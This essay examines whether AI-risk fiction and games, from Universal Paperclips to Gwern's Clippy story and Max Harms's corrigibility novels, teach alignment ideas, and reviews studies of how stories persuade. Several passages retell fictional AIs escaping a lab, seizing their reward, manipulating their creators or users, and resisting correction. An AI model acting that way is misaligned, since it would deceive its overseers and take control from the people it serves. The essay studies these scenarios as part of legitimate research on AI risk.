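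The game also has no rival AI labs. Global Fasteners is a fastener company, and the AI can remove it for $1 million. Lantz's managers could take as long as they liked to check their machine without a competitor getting ahead, but they still don't check it. They give it trust for being useful. They come closest to questioning the AI when it runs out of both wire and money. It then has to admit failure and beg for a new spool, and it loses one point of trust.

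People put up no effective resistance after the HypnoDrones are released. Yudkowsky thinks that is realistic for an AI much smarter than its opponents, but the game gives no reason to believe that an AI would get so far ahead before anyone noticed. The player also can't change the goal. All the interesting decisions are about how to make more clips, not whether to make them. The fixed goal suits the thought experiment well, but it makes the game a poor introduction to alignment research, most of which is about how people could give a machine a better goal or notice in time that it has a bad one.

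### Did it bring anyone into the field?

There is little testimony, and the accounts of players above come mostly from journalists. None of them describes moving into alignment work. In 2019, Jayson_Virissimo's LessWrong post *The Unexpected Philosophical Depths of the Clicker Game Universal Paperclips* linked to a New Yorker article about the game and got three comments. The first comment picks out a passage about a young film-maker who followed a Facebook link to the game and "was entranced".

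Lantz, by contrast, often visited LessWrong before he made the game. If many of its early players came from similar circles, the game may have done more to entertain people who already knew the argument than to introduce it to others.

If just one in 100,000 of the two million people who played *Universal Paperclips* went on to alignment research because of it, that would be 20 people, a useful number in a small field. Journalists writing in October 2017 could not have met them yet, and LessWrong's surveys would probably have missed them too. The game gave many people a vivid picture of one argument, but its effect on careers is unknown.

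Other games have added some of what Lantz left out, but the evidence that they change anyone's plans is no better. One parody built on his code replaces the clips with machine-learning papers and the AutoClippers with interns. The player runs the lab and, at the end, can either open-source an artificial general intelligence or profit from it. Both endings include a question about whether that was the right decision and a thank-you for playing. *Cell to Singularity*, which reached browsers in 2024, is an educational clicker game that runs from the origin of life to a technological singularity.

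*Intelligence Rising* is a more serious strategy game about the race to build advanced AI. It began in 2019 as free-form role-play and later gained an online version. Facilitators run the sessions, which are intended for policymakers and others who have to make plans about AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) collects what the facilitators learned over four years, including recurring storylines and strategies. These observations can show how people behave when they have rivals, which *Universal Paperclips* can't. However, they come from the people running the game, and they concern what players did during the sessions rather than what work they took up afterwards.

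## What did the short stories about AI teach their readers?

The AI stories popular on LessWrong make more specific claims than *Universal Paperclips* does, and many of their readers enjoy checking claims. One physicist wrote 3,000 words about a single paragraph. Readers' objections to these stories are therefore much easier to find than evidence of whether anyone changed careers because of them.

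### Half a megabyte from the stars

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and Einsteins are common. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one star every second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. People read the changes as bits. The pattern starts roughly repeating after 16,384 of them, so it seems to come in rows. After about seven weeks the stars stop. The whole message is 256 rows of 512 cells, with 32 bits in each cell:

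32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits

That is half a megabyte, and it turns out to be a single frame of video. The next frame arrives ten years later. By the third frame, physicists have a decent theory of how things move in the senders' five-dimensional universe.

Millennia later, people realize that the senders have tentacles and are trying to teach them the word "rock". They conclude that they live in a simulation run by fairly unintelligent aliens, and that they should pretend to be unintelligent too. They persuade the aliens to give them Internet access, read the aliens' science, and trick someone into mixing vials that arrive in the mail. The vials produce nanomachines, and the aliens never suspect anything. All this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans, a speed-up of about 60 billion, so each second for the aliens gives the humans about 1,900 years to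 think.

A reader naturally sides with the humans and only gradually notices that the humans are in the position of an AI in a box. They are much faster than the aliens and would rather not depend on someone else's computer, but they don't hate the aliens.

Yudkowsky then steps out of the story to make the claim that caused the trouble. A superintelligence watching through a webcam, he writes, would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. It might not be the leading hypothesis, but it would be under consideration. Three frames matter because three positions, x₁, x₂ and x₃, taken at equal intervals Δt, are the fewest that give an acceleration:

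a = (x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) ÷ Δt²

Yudkowsky compares this with Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every explanation a computer could run and gives simpler ones more weight. On average, one bit can rule out at most half of the remaining probability. Twenty perfectly informative bits could therefore pick one explanation out of a million, and a single frame has four million bits. He argues that there is a limit to what a mind can learn from data, but that it is far above what people manage.

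### Can anyone get Einstein from an apple?

titotal, a computational physicist, replied in 2023 in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* titotal accepts a good deal of the argument. Two frames of a slightly rotating apple could be enough to work out that objects exist in three dimensions, and a third could suggest acceleration. After that, new frames add very little, because they mostly repeat the old ones. A 400-megapixel camera with the lens cap on records plenty of bits and hardly any information.

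Newton's theory also says that apples attract each other, and a webcam can't see this. For two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, the force is

F = Gm² ÷ r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1²) ÷ 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

The gravitational attraction between the apples would move each one about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds. titotal's figure is smaller because titotal forgot to divide the force by the apple's mass, but no webcam could detect either distance. A gentle breeze pushes more than seven billion times as hard as this attraction. The camera would show two apples falling side by side without getting any closer, which looks like evidence against attraction. To explain the fall by gravity, the AI would have to imagine an enormous mass offscreen, when it could simply suppose that the ground pulls on things.

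Another of titotal's alternatives, that the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, helps Yudkowsky's argument. Einstein's route to general relativity started from nearly the same thought, that somebody in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration. A mind that already knew the necessary geometry could well put the theory on its list of possible explanations.

But nothing in the video would move general relativity up the list. The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton came from centuries of observing Mercury and from photographs of starlight during an eclipse. titotal also admits that the apple and grass pictured in the essay are a trick, made with computer graphics. The software didn't include general relativity, so an AI that confidently deduced it from those pictures would have been wrong.

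Yudkowsky and titotal disagree partly about the word "hypothesis". titotal takes the passage to mean that the AI would think Einstein's theory fairly likely, and on that reading titotal is right. Yudkowsky's wording is more cautious, and on his reading the claim may be true but is much less impressive, since a long enough list of hypotheses contains nearly everything.

None of this affects the plot much. The humans in the story escape after they get onto the aliens' Internet and read physics papers that record experiments the humans could never have done. Today's language models are trained on textbooks, and titotal agrees that no real AI would have only two frames to work with.

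An early commenter on Overcoming Bias raised an objection that does affect the plot: knowing the aliens' physics, or even something about their planet, wouldn't tell the humans how to manipulate anybody, because it leaves a huge range of possible psychologies. Yudkowsky's humans do get to watch for a million years before they have to say anything, which presumably makes manipulation easier. The same commenter thought that an AI able to contact the people of 2008 could do as it liked with them, but that a better-prepared world might encrypt and monitor its communications.

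People who write about AI still use the story to explain what a large gap in speed would mean. An introduction to alignment on LessWrong from December 2025 links to it. Arthur Frost rewrote it for an animated video in 2024, and Yudkowsky reviewed the new text. This suggests that people find the story useful for teaching, but doesn't show that they learned the idea from it.

### Friendship and ponies

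The AI in *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012) is much nicer than a paperclip maximizer. According to the story's TV Tropes page, Hasbro commissions an online My Little Pony game from a studio run by Hanna, a leading AI expert. She builds an AI version of the ruling pony, Princess Celestia, and gives it one drive, to satisfy everybody's values through friendship and ponies, with their consent.

CelestAI, as readers call it, does exactly this by inviting people to upload their minds into the game, where they live very happily as ponies. It needs their consent, but it understands each person well enough to get it. By the end it has turned the Earth, and then much of the universe, into computers to run more pony worlds. Hanna also had to define "human" in advance, so when CelestAI meets aliens who don't fit the definition, it uses them as raw material.

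Most of Hanna's goal is right. She asked for people's actual values to be satisfied, which is far better than asking for paperclips, and she required their consent. The damage comes from the few words she got slightly wrong or didn't think about. The consent rule has the same weakness as Voldemort's Vow. It forbids one kind of action but leaves a very capable mind free to arrange everything else, so it doesn't protect anyone who will certainly say yes after the right conversation.

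Readers disagree about how bad this ending is. One on LessWrong could "live with CelestAI" and wasn't sure that the typical outcome would be as good. Another commenter there argued that training is more likely to produce something like CelestAI than a paperclip maximizer. The essay *Varieties of Doom* calls the novella "quasi-utopian" and borrows its answer to a particular problem. If a machine is better than everyone at everything, people may feel useless and have nobody who wants their company, so CelestAI creates a circle of friends for each person. Readers can take the novella as a warning, a design proposal or both, but it has at least made them think about what they want from an AI.

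The strongest objection came from the novella's author, Iceman, who complains in *All of iceman's Comments + Replies* that MIRI expected AI to arrive as a hand-built system with an explicit goal, which would then improve itself explosively. Deep learning doesn't look like that, and Iceman sees no sign that it will produce a sudden takeover or a treacherous turn. This undercuts the novella too, because typing a sentence like Hanna's into a neural network doesn't produce a machine that obeys it to the letter.

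Other forum members answered that Iceman had given up too early. One argued that explosive self-improvement could start only once AI systems could develop their own software without close help from a skilled programmer, which they couldn't yet do. That argument looks stronger now that AI writes most of the code at the leading labs. Iceman also wanted critics of AI to follow a rule from computer security and show a working attack before asking anybody to worry. Someone pointed out that cryptographers were holding conferences on defences against quantum computers in 2006, when the best demonstration was factoring 15 into 3 × 5.

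### The machine that only answers questions

In *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), the alignment researcher Abram Demski asks whether a machine could be dangerous if, unlike CelestAI, it aimed only to be accurate. A start-up is building a device to predict whatever people ask about, from the weather to elections. An intern points out that if everybody uses it, its predictions will change what happens. If it predicts that a stock will fall, for example, people will sell. Several predictions could therefore each turn out to be correct, and the machine has to pick one somehow.

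The founder is horrified by the idea of giving the machine values, because customers would call it a manipulator. He decides that it will stay objective and give whichever answer has the lowest expected error.

An example with invented numbers shows why this isn't neutral. Suppose that customers ask how likely a bank is to fail. If the machine answers 5%, they stay calm and the chance really is 5%. If it answers 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance really is 99%. Both answers are honest. A common way to score such a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it doesn't. For an honest forecast of p, the expected score is p(1 − p):

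- For 5%, it is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475.
- For 99%, it is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099.

Under the founder's rule, the machine picks the second answer, which ruins the bank, only because a certain disaster is easier to predict than a probable escape.

One reader found the parable "incredibly useful" as a concrete case of a powerful AI that seems harmless, but strongly disliked its ninth part. In that part, the machine appears to shape people's personalities on purpose, even when this makes it somewhat less accurate in the short run. The reader thought this contradicted the rest of the story, which works because nobody, including the machine, has a plan.

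Others doubted that a predictor would behave this way. It would have to work out how people will react to its answer, then choose among the answers that would still be true after people react. An ordinary learning system might do neither. Demski replied that one critic was describing a system very different from most machine learning and had left out inner alignment failure. Somebody else suggested that a machine that repeatedly adjusts its answer to fit people's likely reactions will rarely guarantee an outcome, but may often make one more likely.

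Whether the machine learns to give self-fulfilling answers depends on its training data. If developers train it only on events from before its release, its answers can't have affected those events, so training doesn't reward it for having influence. If they keep retraining it on what happens afterwards, training starts to reward self-fulfilling answers because they turn out to be correct. Developers train language models to predict text, and more and more of that text comes from language models or from people who have consulted them, so Demski's question is less hypothetical than it was in 2019.

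### A takeover with references

In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), Gwern set out to imagine a "hard takeoff" using only effects that machine-learning researchers had already reported. In a hard takeoff, an AI goes from unremarkable to unstoppable within days or weeks. The story's chapters run from "1 Second" to "1 Century".

A tired researcher at a company called MoogleBook starts an experiment to satisfy a reviewer, then goes out to the bars. The program, HQU, evolves neural networks and tests them on a huge range of tasks. International rules require a month's notice for any run above 50,000 petaflop-days of computing, a limit governments chose after an incident with something called FluttershAI. The researcher keeps his run just below the limit so he won't miss his deadline.

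Around three in the morning, HQU works out that it is an agent in training and that its reward is a piece of software. It has also read an old web page about an evil AI named Clippy. HQU is very good at imitating characters, and Clippy's situation looks a lot like its own, so it assigns a 0.001% probability to being Clippy. If it is Clippy, it could seize control of its reward, and the payoff would be so large that even this tiny chance starts to affect its choices. A reader suggested calling this Clippy's Wager, after Pascal's argument for believing in God.

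HQU then treats its own behaviour as evidence. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (chance that Clippy would do this ÷ chance that a safe AI would)

HQU acts suspiciously because it thinks it may be Clippy, and each suspicious act strengthens that suspicion. If each act is ten times as likely from Clippy as from another AI, odds that start at 1 to 100,000 become even after five acts. HQU soon breaks into a badly written website and copies itself out.

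Clippy then quickly steals cryptocurrency, rents computers, finds a flaw in Linux and spreads to a billion devices. A carefully designed government AI, LevAIthan, notices and tells its overseers to push the big red button. They don't have the authority, so they rerun the analysis to make sure. When governments finally restrict the Internet, the companies that follow the rules go offline, but Clippy mostly stays online. Near the end, Gwern writes that "the deaths, however, are real," even after granting every philosophical objection and agreeing that Clippy only fake-thinks and fake-plans.

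Gwern first shows readers a clean version of the text and puts the annotated version at the end. A reader who has dismissed it all as made-up jargon then discovers that much of it links to published papers. This is a clever way to teach people how strange the field had already become by 2022. The LessWrong moderator who featured the story hoped that everything even vaguely like it would remain fiction.

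One expert who knew many of the papers, which are real, couldn't see how they fit together into one machine. After reading the opening several times, the expert still couldn't work out what HQU was. If it is a single network that the program discards after each round of tasks, it is unclear how HQU keeps its plans. If computers in the story are powerful enough to search through so many of these networks, a less ambitious program should already have taken over the world.

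Another reader objected that no cryptocurrency does its secret proofs with the rounded decimal arithmetic that Clippy exploits. Gwern explains this in the story, where Clippy later learns that the currency's designers chose the odd arithmetic to hide a back door of their own.

By late 2026, real systems have caught up with some of Gwern's assumptions:

| What the story assumes | How it looks in late 2026 |
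|---|---|
| One model learns language, programming and web browsing | Correct. The leading models do all three |
| Developers let AI agents onto the live Internet because simulated websites are too limited | Largely correct, and some agents have done things there that nobody intended |
| AI finds serious flaws in software that people have checked for years | Correct |
| A model realizes that it is in training | Partly correct. Models often suspect that they are in a test |
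| A small experiment overtakes the largest models by luck | No public example. The strongest models come from companies with enormous budgets |
| One AI goes from its first break-in to world control within weeks | Has not happened |

Gwern predicted well what models would be able to do and how casually people would give them access. Events so far have not supported the story's assumptions about a lucky small run and a very short timetable. The plot depends on both, because with slower progress the researcher would have come back to work in time and other companies would have had similar systems.

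### Max Harms and the willingness to be corrected

Max Harms wrote novels about AI before he became known for research on it. The narrator of *Crystal Society* (2016), the first of three, is one of several minds that share a robot. Each mind has its own goal, and they bargain and scheme against one another. Harms now works at MIRI on corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.

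Max Harms's interest in AI alignment came before his novels and led to both his fiction and his research. In October 2025 he told Robert Wiblin in an interview for 80,000 Hours that he had been in the field "since 2011 or something", which is about five years before *Crystal Society*.

Harms explains corrigibility with the enchanted brooms in Disney's *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse tells them to fetch water, changes his mind, and can't make them stop. Researchers first tried to design an AI that had a useful goal and would also accept being switched off. This is hard because an AI that rates shutdown as bad will resist it, and one that rates it as good will switch itself off at once or behave alarmingly until somebody else does. The AI has to be indifferent to shutdown, but any other goal it has will give it a reason to prefer one outcome.

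Harms's proposal, Corrigibility as a Singular Target, is to build an AI whose only goal is to keep its human operators informed, in control and able to fix it. Harms expects training to miss this target somewhat, but a nearly corrigible AI might look for its own flaws and report them, and people could then bring it closer to the target.

The weak point is the word "nearly". Harms gives the example of an AI that is 99% corrigible and 1% interested in paperclips. Say that escaping from the lab would cost it c units of corrigibility and gain it p units of paperclips. It escapes if

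0.01p > 0.99c, or p > 99c

This never happens if the value it assigns to paperclips levels off at a low enough point, but if every extra clip counts as much as the last, a galaxy full of them will easily be worth it. Wiblin asked how anyone would know which side wins, and Harms answered, "You don't." He calls the approach extremely dangerous, would prefer that companies stopped racing, and says practically nobody has tested the idea in experiments.

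He put it into a novel instead, the spy thriller *Red Heart* (2025). In the blurb on the book's Corrections Bookstore page, Chen Bai returns to China as an alignment expert, secretly working for the CIA, and gets a job at a hidden government laboratory in the mountains of Guizhou. There he meets Yunna, the world's first artificial general intelligence, who seems much less like a weapon than he expected.

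Bayesian Investor's *Red Heart* (2025), a review on a long-standing blog about forecasting and AI, describes the novel as more realistic than *Crystal Society* and so close to the present that it is almost historical fiction. The review considers it a decent picture of how corrigibility would work if done right, though no substitute for the technical writing. It also raises the best objection, which applies to the research too, that making an AI obey its operators leaves open who the operators should be. This question matters a lot in a story about a secret state laboratory, but the novel deals with it only briefly and implies, without much argument, that a large number of people can't share control.

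Another enthusiastic reviewer, in *I Read Red Heart and I Heart It*, thought the plot was more believable than *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast written as a story, but found Yunna a little too capable. Harms replied in the comments that he had imagined a model around the size of a "GPT-6.5" and asked for specifics. These readers typically treat fiction this way, as a set of estimates that might need revising.

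Much of the other praise comes from people close to the subject. *A review of Red Heart, the new alignment novel by Max Harms* was written by a friend of his, who discloses the friendship and praises the ending for avoiding both utopia and extinction. NetGalley quotes an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind and a "Zhang San, Senior AI Executive", whose name is roughly the Chinese equivalent of John Doe. When the enthusiastic review appeared, *Red Heart* had one rating with a written review on Goodreads, and *Crystal Society* had 81. A novel with so few readers can hardly have brought many people into the field, though it may have helped some researchers picture what corrigibility would look like.

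Newer stories focus more on the people who build AI. The narrator of *The Company Man* improves the learning algorithms of a short-video app. He calls the people he walks past on his way to the company campus "fentanyl zombies", because the irony helps him live with the job. He thinks his kind, clever colleagues are worse than he is, since they don't seem to need the irony. The story is less about how AI works than about how decent people keep working on something they believe is harmful. *Agent 002* (Growiec, 2025), Growiec's second story about AI destroying humanity, begins with a complaint that people can't imagine an intelligence unlike their own: the Greek gods behaved like Greeks, and the Lion King was only supposedly a lion. Growiec translated the story from Polish with the help of GPT-4o.

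### Did a short story turn anyone toward alignment?

Alex Turner and Sonia Joseph have described how HPMOR influenced them, but researchers who say that a short story influenced them are hard to find.

The boldest claim comes second-hand from *Noosphere89's Shortform*, where Noosphere89 credits Turner and another forum member, JDP, with observing that a "major influx" of people worried about AI came from HPMOR and *Friendship Is Optimal*. Noosphere89 concluded that much of the worry rests on fan fiction and deserves little belief.

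LessWrong's surveys show that HPMOR brought many readers to the forum, but hardly any respondents named other fiction, even after *Friendship Is Optimal* came out. Most of that story's first readers were already on the forum. In the launch note, which appears alongside *Politics Is Upstream of AI* (2016), Iceman thanks the LessWrong members who helped edit the story.

When somebody replied that the claim was clearly false, Noosphere89 made a weaker one, that many of the forum's non-experts might be relying on stories without realizing it. That is possible, and a survey about referrals couldn't detect it, because someone can arrive through a blog and still get their mental picture of a takeover from Clippy. Another reader, a self-described "doomer", had avoided HPMOR for this reason and didn't read much fiction.

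## Can a story or game teach what an argument cannot?

An argument that AI could be dangerous has premises that a reader can accept or reject. A story or game may make a danger vivid, as when a player of *Universal Paperclips* watches Earth's matter run out. It can give people practice in seeing a problem from the agent's point of view and make them feel that the outcome matters. It can also help them imagine themselves doing alignment work, which is roughly what Alex Turner says HPMOR did for him. None of this adds a premise to the argument, so someone who cries when Hermione dies has no better reason than before to think that a superintelligent machine would resist being switched off.

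People often accept an argument and then do nothing about it. A story or game might change what they believe or do when a plain statement of the same ideas would not. Testing this requires comparing the story or game with an argument, but most experimenters have compared stories with nothing.

### What absorption does to a reader

Psychologists call absorption in a story "transportation." *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) measured it with 15 questions, such as whether readers could picture the events and whether their minds wandered. Scores could range from 15 to 105.

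In their first experiment, 97 students read "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page account of a psychiatric patient stabbing a little girl to death. They then answered questions about things the story implied but never stated, such as how common stabbings are and whether psychiatric patients should be allowed out unsupervised. Students who were more absorbed in the story tended to give answers closer to what it implied. Two more experiments, with 69 and 274 students, showed the same tendency, although no single belief differed reliably in all three.

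Green and Brock tested whether people who already think malls are dangerous get more absorbed in a story about a murder in one. They asked 50 students for their opinions five to nine weeks before the students read the story, and those opinions didn't predict how absorbed the students became.

The proposed explanation is that absorbed readers argue back less. In the experiment with 69 students, readers went back over the text and circled any "false notes", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or didn't make sense. The more absorbed half circled about 4 and the less absorbed half about 10.5. This fits the explanation, but noticing false notes could instead be what kept some readers from getting absorbed.

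The last experiment is better evidence, because the experimenters decided who would be distracted. They used a gentler story, in which a starving boy and his dog are stranded on an ice floe and neither eats the other. Some readers had to look for words too difficult for a nine- or ten-year-old, which lowered their average absorption from 63.8 to 59.0. Their agreement with statements about loyalty and friendship averaged 4.65 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.86 for undistracted readers and 4.50 for people who had read an unrelated story or none. The distracted readers also remembered slightly less, and one way of adjusting for this weakened the result.

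Labeling a story as fact or fiction made little difference in Green and Brock's experiments. In the earlier ones, many students couldn't remember which label the story had. In the last one, students had to circle the right label before they started reading, and the label still had no effect.

Enjoying thinking didn't protect students either. Those who scored high on a standard test of how much people enjoy thinking circled about as many false notes as the others, and the two groups' story-related beliefs didn't differ. LessWrong's readers might hope to be an exception, and titotal's long reply about the falling apple shows that at least one of them can find many false notes.

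### How large are the effects?

Braddock and Dillard (2016) combined dozens of studies in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*. The correlation between getting a story and agreeing with it was 0.17 for beliefs, 0.19 for attitudes and 0.17 for intentions. For behaviour it was 0.23, but that figure comes from only five studies. With two groups of equal size, a correlation *r* converts into a gap *d* between the averages, measured in standard deviations (the usual spread of people's answers):

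d = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²)

A correlation of 0.17 means that the average beliefs of readers and non-readers differ by about 0.35 standard deviations. If one person has read the story and another hasn't, the reader's belief will be closer to the story's view about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the story had no effect.

Other reviewers have found smaller effects. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, which covers 25 studies and 9,330 people, reports a correlation of only 0.063. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) analysed 77 experimental comparisons involving film, television, radio and podcasts, with 24,380 participants.

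| What the reviewers compared | Gap in standard deviations | How often the story's audience is closer to its message |
|---|---|---|
| Story or no story, beliefs (Braddock and Dillard) | 0.35 | 60% |
| Health story or no health story (*Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*) | 0.13 | 54% |
| Film or broadcast story or none, all settings (Rahmani and colleagues) | 0.24 | 57% |
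| The same, laboratory only | 0.32 | 59% |
| The same, field experiments only | 0.11, not clearly above zero | 53% |
| Film or broadcast story or a plain message with the same content | 0.23, not clearly above zero | 56% |

These effects are modest, and they shrink outside the laboratory, where people can look away. The health review also found that printed stories had no significant effect, though audio and video did. That gives some reason to doubt the influence of HPMOR, which is extremely long and entirely in print. However, people who choose a novel and stay up reading it are in a very different position from people whom a researcher gives a story about cancer screening.

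Only the last row of the table tests the claim. Rahmani and colleagues found just 14 comparisons of this kind, and the 95% interval runs from −0.13 to 0.60, so stories might be much better than plain messages or slightly worse. Some other reviewers have found that stories do better than plain messages at changing attitudes and intentions, but not beliefs. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a review of health campaigns, recommends statistics for changing beliefs and attitudes, and stories for changing intentions, which depend more on feeling. On that view, a story would be a poor way to convince someone that AI is dangerous but a decent way to get a person who already thinks so to act.

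Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that people want to watch them. Nearly all the experiments they reviewed could not detect this advantage, because the researchers showed the message to every participant. A story can teach people what an argument cannot if they would finish the story but not the argument. Very likely, fewer people would have read an essay on instrumental convergence than played *Universal Paperclips*.

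Films and programmes made only to entertain were also about as persuasive as works made to educate, with gaps of 0.24 and 0.23. This suggests that a work can influence people even if nobody planned it as a way into the field, although the two groups of stories covered very different topics.

### Killer robots and nerve agents

The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young tested whether science fiction turns people against autonomous weapons. They write in Good Authority that they asked 1,000 Americans which films and series they had seen from a list that included several featuring killer robots. Half answered this before giving their views on the weapons, so they had the films fresh in mind, and half answered it afterwards. Overall, neither this reminder nor the phrase "killer robots" significantly changed respondents' views.

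People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened this among the most devoted fans. But fans had chosen to watch the films themselves, so they may have been different from the start. A reminder is also very little exposure to fiction. In an experiment by the psychologist Markus Appel and others, participants who watched an entire film with a humanoid robot in a main role came away with a clearer idea of what such robots are, although the robot in the film was fictional.

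*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment on vividness in which 1,794 people read a short text about an AI risk, such as a deepfake or a biased facial-recognition system. One version followed a single victim and the other used statistics. Both raised concern, but the version about a single victim raised it more, apparently because readers found it more vivid. The most compelling text was about someone harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed, and it was the only one about a hypothetical future event.

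A commenter objected that raising concern is a poor goal unless people also understand something true. The researchers partly agreed and said they weren't judging whether more concern would be good. They added that extinction is hard to present this way because its billions of victims haven't been harmed yet. According to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, an experiment with more than 10,000 people found that stories of catastrophe raise concern, but present harms such as job loss and disinformation worry people more.

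Arguments can also move people. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 52% of readers said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic AI risk after a three-minute explainer. But the explainer was partly a story, based on AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's comparison to a child who inherits a huge company and has to hire adults to run it. Arguments without a story did less well in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Readers found all of them only modestly compelling, including one that served as a control, and the appeal to expert opinion did worst.

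Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, set an argument directly against a scenario, and did so with AI experts. Each participant read one of four texts:

- an argument about alignment by Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook
- an older warning about technology in general by the computer scientist Bill Joy
- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
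- a Wired article about AI that didn't mention catastrophe

Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements, such as whether people can always switch off a misbehaving AI. Concern rose slightly, but Field found no significant differences between the texts. Participants rated Russell's argument the most convincing. When asked what was wrong with the reading, one expert complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

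The experiment was too small to settle much. Of 111 experts, 87 continued past the reading, about 22 per text. A simple comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.85 standard deviations, more than twice the typical effect of a story. Asking people before and after makes smaller gaps somewhat easier to detect, but Field could easily have missed an advantage of typical size for either text.

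The survey also shows that a game might still have much to teach these experts. About 63% of them had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, yet 51% agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control. A few hours of *Universal Paperclips* would at least have shown those who didn't agree why someone might.

### A story about yourself

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that talk of extinction has failed to produce lasting public campaigns, partly because people can't connect it with their own lives. Several of the writers work for campaigning organizations, so this is partly a professional judgment.

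*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to supply the missing connection, using problems other than AI risk. People answered questions about their lives and then spent about six minutes writing a story with an AI's help. In one experiment, the story had them waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of a cut in research training. In the other, the story had a cyberattack on satellites disrupt their day. Other participants read an expert's story on the same issue or used the same tool to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

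People who wrote about their own lives felt the risk was closer than people who read the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding (1,007 people) and 0.38 for satellites (894 people). The effect on their policy views was less consistent. Their support was higher than that of the story's readers by 0.16 for science funding and 0.54 for satellites. For science funding, it was only 0.10 higher than among people who had written about something unrelated, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

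Closeness also predicted people's policy views better than transportation did. Ashkinaze and colleagues didn't assign closeness at random, so they can't be sure it caused the change. But the result fits Turner's account of HPMOR, in which he writes about himself rather than about being absorbed in the story.

### Games from the villain's side

A game can let people practise what it warns about. In *Bad News*, a browser game about misinformation, players build a following by spreading fake news, much as players of *Universal Paperclips* learn about a dangerous AI by playing as one. In three experiments published in 2021, the psychologist Rakoen Maertens and colleagues compared people who played *Bad News* with people who played Tetris. The *Bad News* players were better at recognizing misleading headlines afterwards.

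The benefit lasted at least three months when the researchers kept testing people, but it was no longer significant after two months without testing. The repeated tests probably worked as practice. If the same is true of AI risk, players will mostly lose what the game taught unless they keep practicing, for example by arguing about AI on a forum.

Experiments with games about AI itself are smaller. *"GenAI Defaults to Bias!" Gamify AI Literacy Through Reflections on Prompts* (2025) tested ten groups of three people, mostly friends, before and after they spent an hour playing a party game about image generators. Each answer scored 1 if it was accurate, 0 if the player had no clear idea and −1 if it was wrong. This scoring is useful because it catches players who come away with a new mistake, which asking how concerned they are would miss. But all 30 people played the same game, so the experiment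 can't show whether an hour with a good article would have taught them as much.

In *Cracking Aegis* (2025), players attack an AI's privacy protections and see how well tricks such as emotional manipulation work. Afterwards they said they would be more careful with their own data. People often say this just after a warning, and it is weak evidence about what they do a month later.

These experiments provide little evidence on whether a game's rules persuade people better than telling them the same thing. To find out, a study would need to have one group play the game and another read its rules and their consequences, then test both groups some months later.

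### Knowledge, or only belief?

Suppose that a story does change someone's mind. Philosophers disagree about whether that person has learned anything.

In *Love's Knowledge* (1990), Martha Nussbaum argues that some truths about how to live can be stated properly only in the form of a novel. A rule such as "be considerate" doesn't specify what to notice in a particular room with particular people. A good novel trains the reader to notice, which is more like learning a skill than learning a list of facts. A plot summary can't provide this training.

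Jerome Stolnitz argued in *On the Cognitive Triviality of Art* (1992) that the truths we learn from art are trivial. The only lesson he could find in *Pride and Prejudice* was something like the fact that pride and prejudice keep attractive people apart. He thought this was banal as a general truth, and that people could know it without reading Jane Austen. The novel also can't confirm it, because its events are made up and novelists, unlike scientists, don't have to produce evidence for their claims.

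Green and Brock's results help Stolnitz. If readers move toward a story's message whether it comes to them as fact or fiction, their change of mind is not a response to evidence. In terms of probability, what matters is

chance of being persuaded if the claim is true ÷ chance of being persuaded if it is false

If a gifted writer could persuade a reader of a claim equally well whether it is true or false, being persuaded gives the reader no reason to believe it. The reader may also come away with false expectations.

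Nussbaum's argument works better for skills, because readers can try them out. For example, they can use Harry's habit of choosing the test in advance in their next argument at home and see whether it helps. *Universal Paperclips* is somewhere in between, and it shows that a person can get an idea from fiction and the justification for it elsewhere. The game's rules don't prove anything about real machines, but the reasoning for buying processors doesn't depend on Lantz's numbers, so players can check it outside the game.

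### From an attitude to a career

None of the experiments above measured effects on careers, but a small average effect can matter a lot when the outcome is rare. If interest in alignment work follows a bell curve and only the most interested person in 10,000 changes careers, 100 people in a million will do so. A story that moved everyone's interest up by 0.11 standard deviations, the average in Rahmani and colleagues' field experiments, would raise that number to about 155. A shift of 0.24, still too small to notice in any one reader, would raise it to about 250.

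This depends heavily on stories affecting everyone equally, and the evidence on that conflicts. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that their stories mostly affected people who would otherwise have felt that the issue had nothing to do with them. If fiction about AI works like that, it makes indifferent people slightly less indifferent and produces hardly any extra researchers. Carpenter and Young, by contrast, found an effect only among the most devoted science-fiction fans, who seem much more likely to enter the field.

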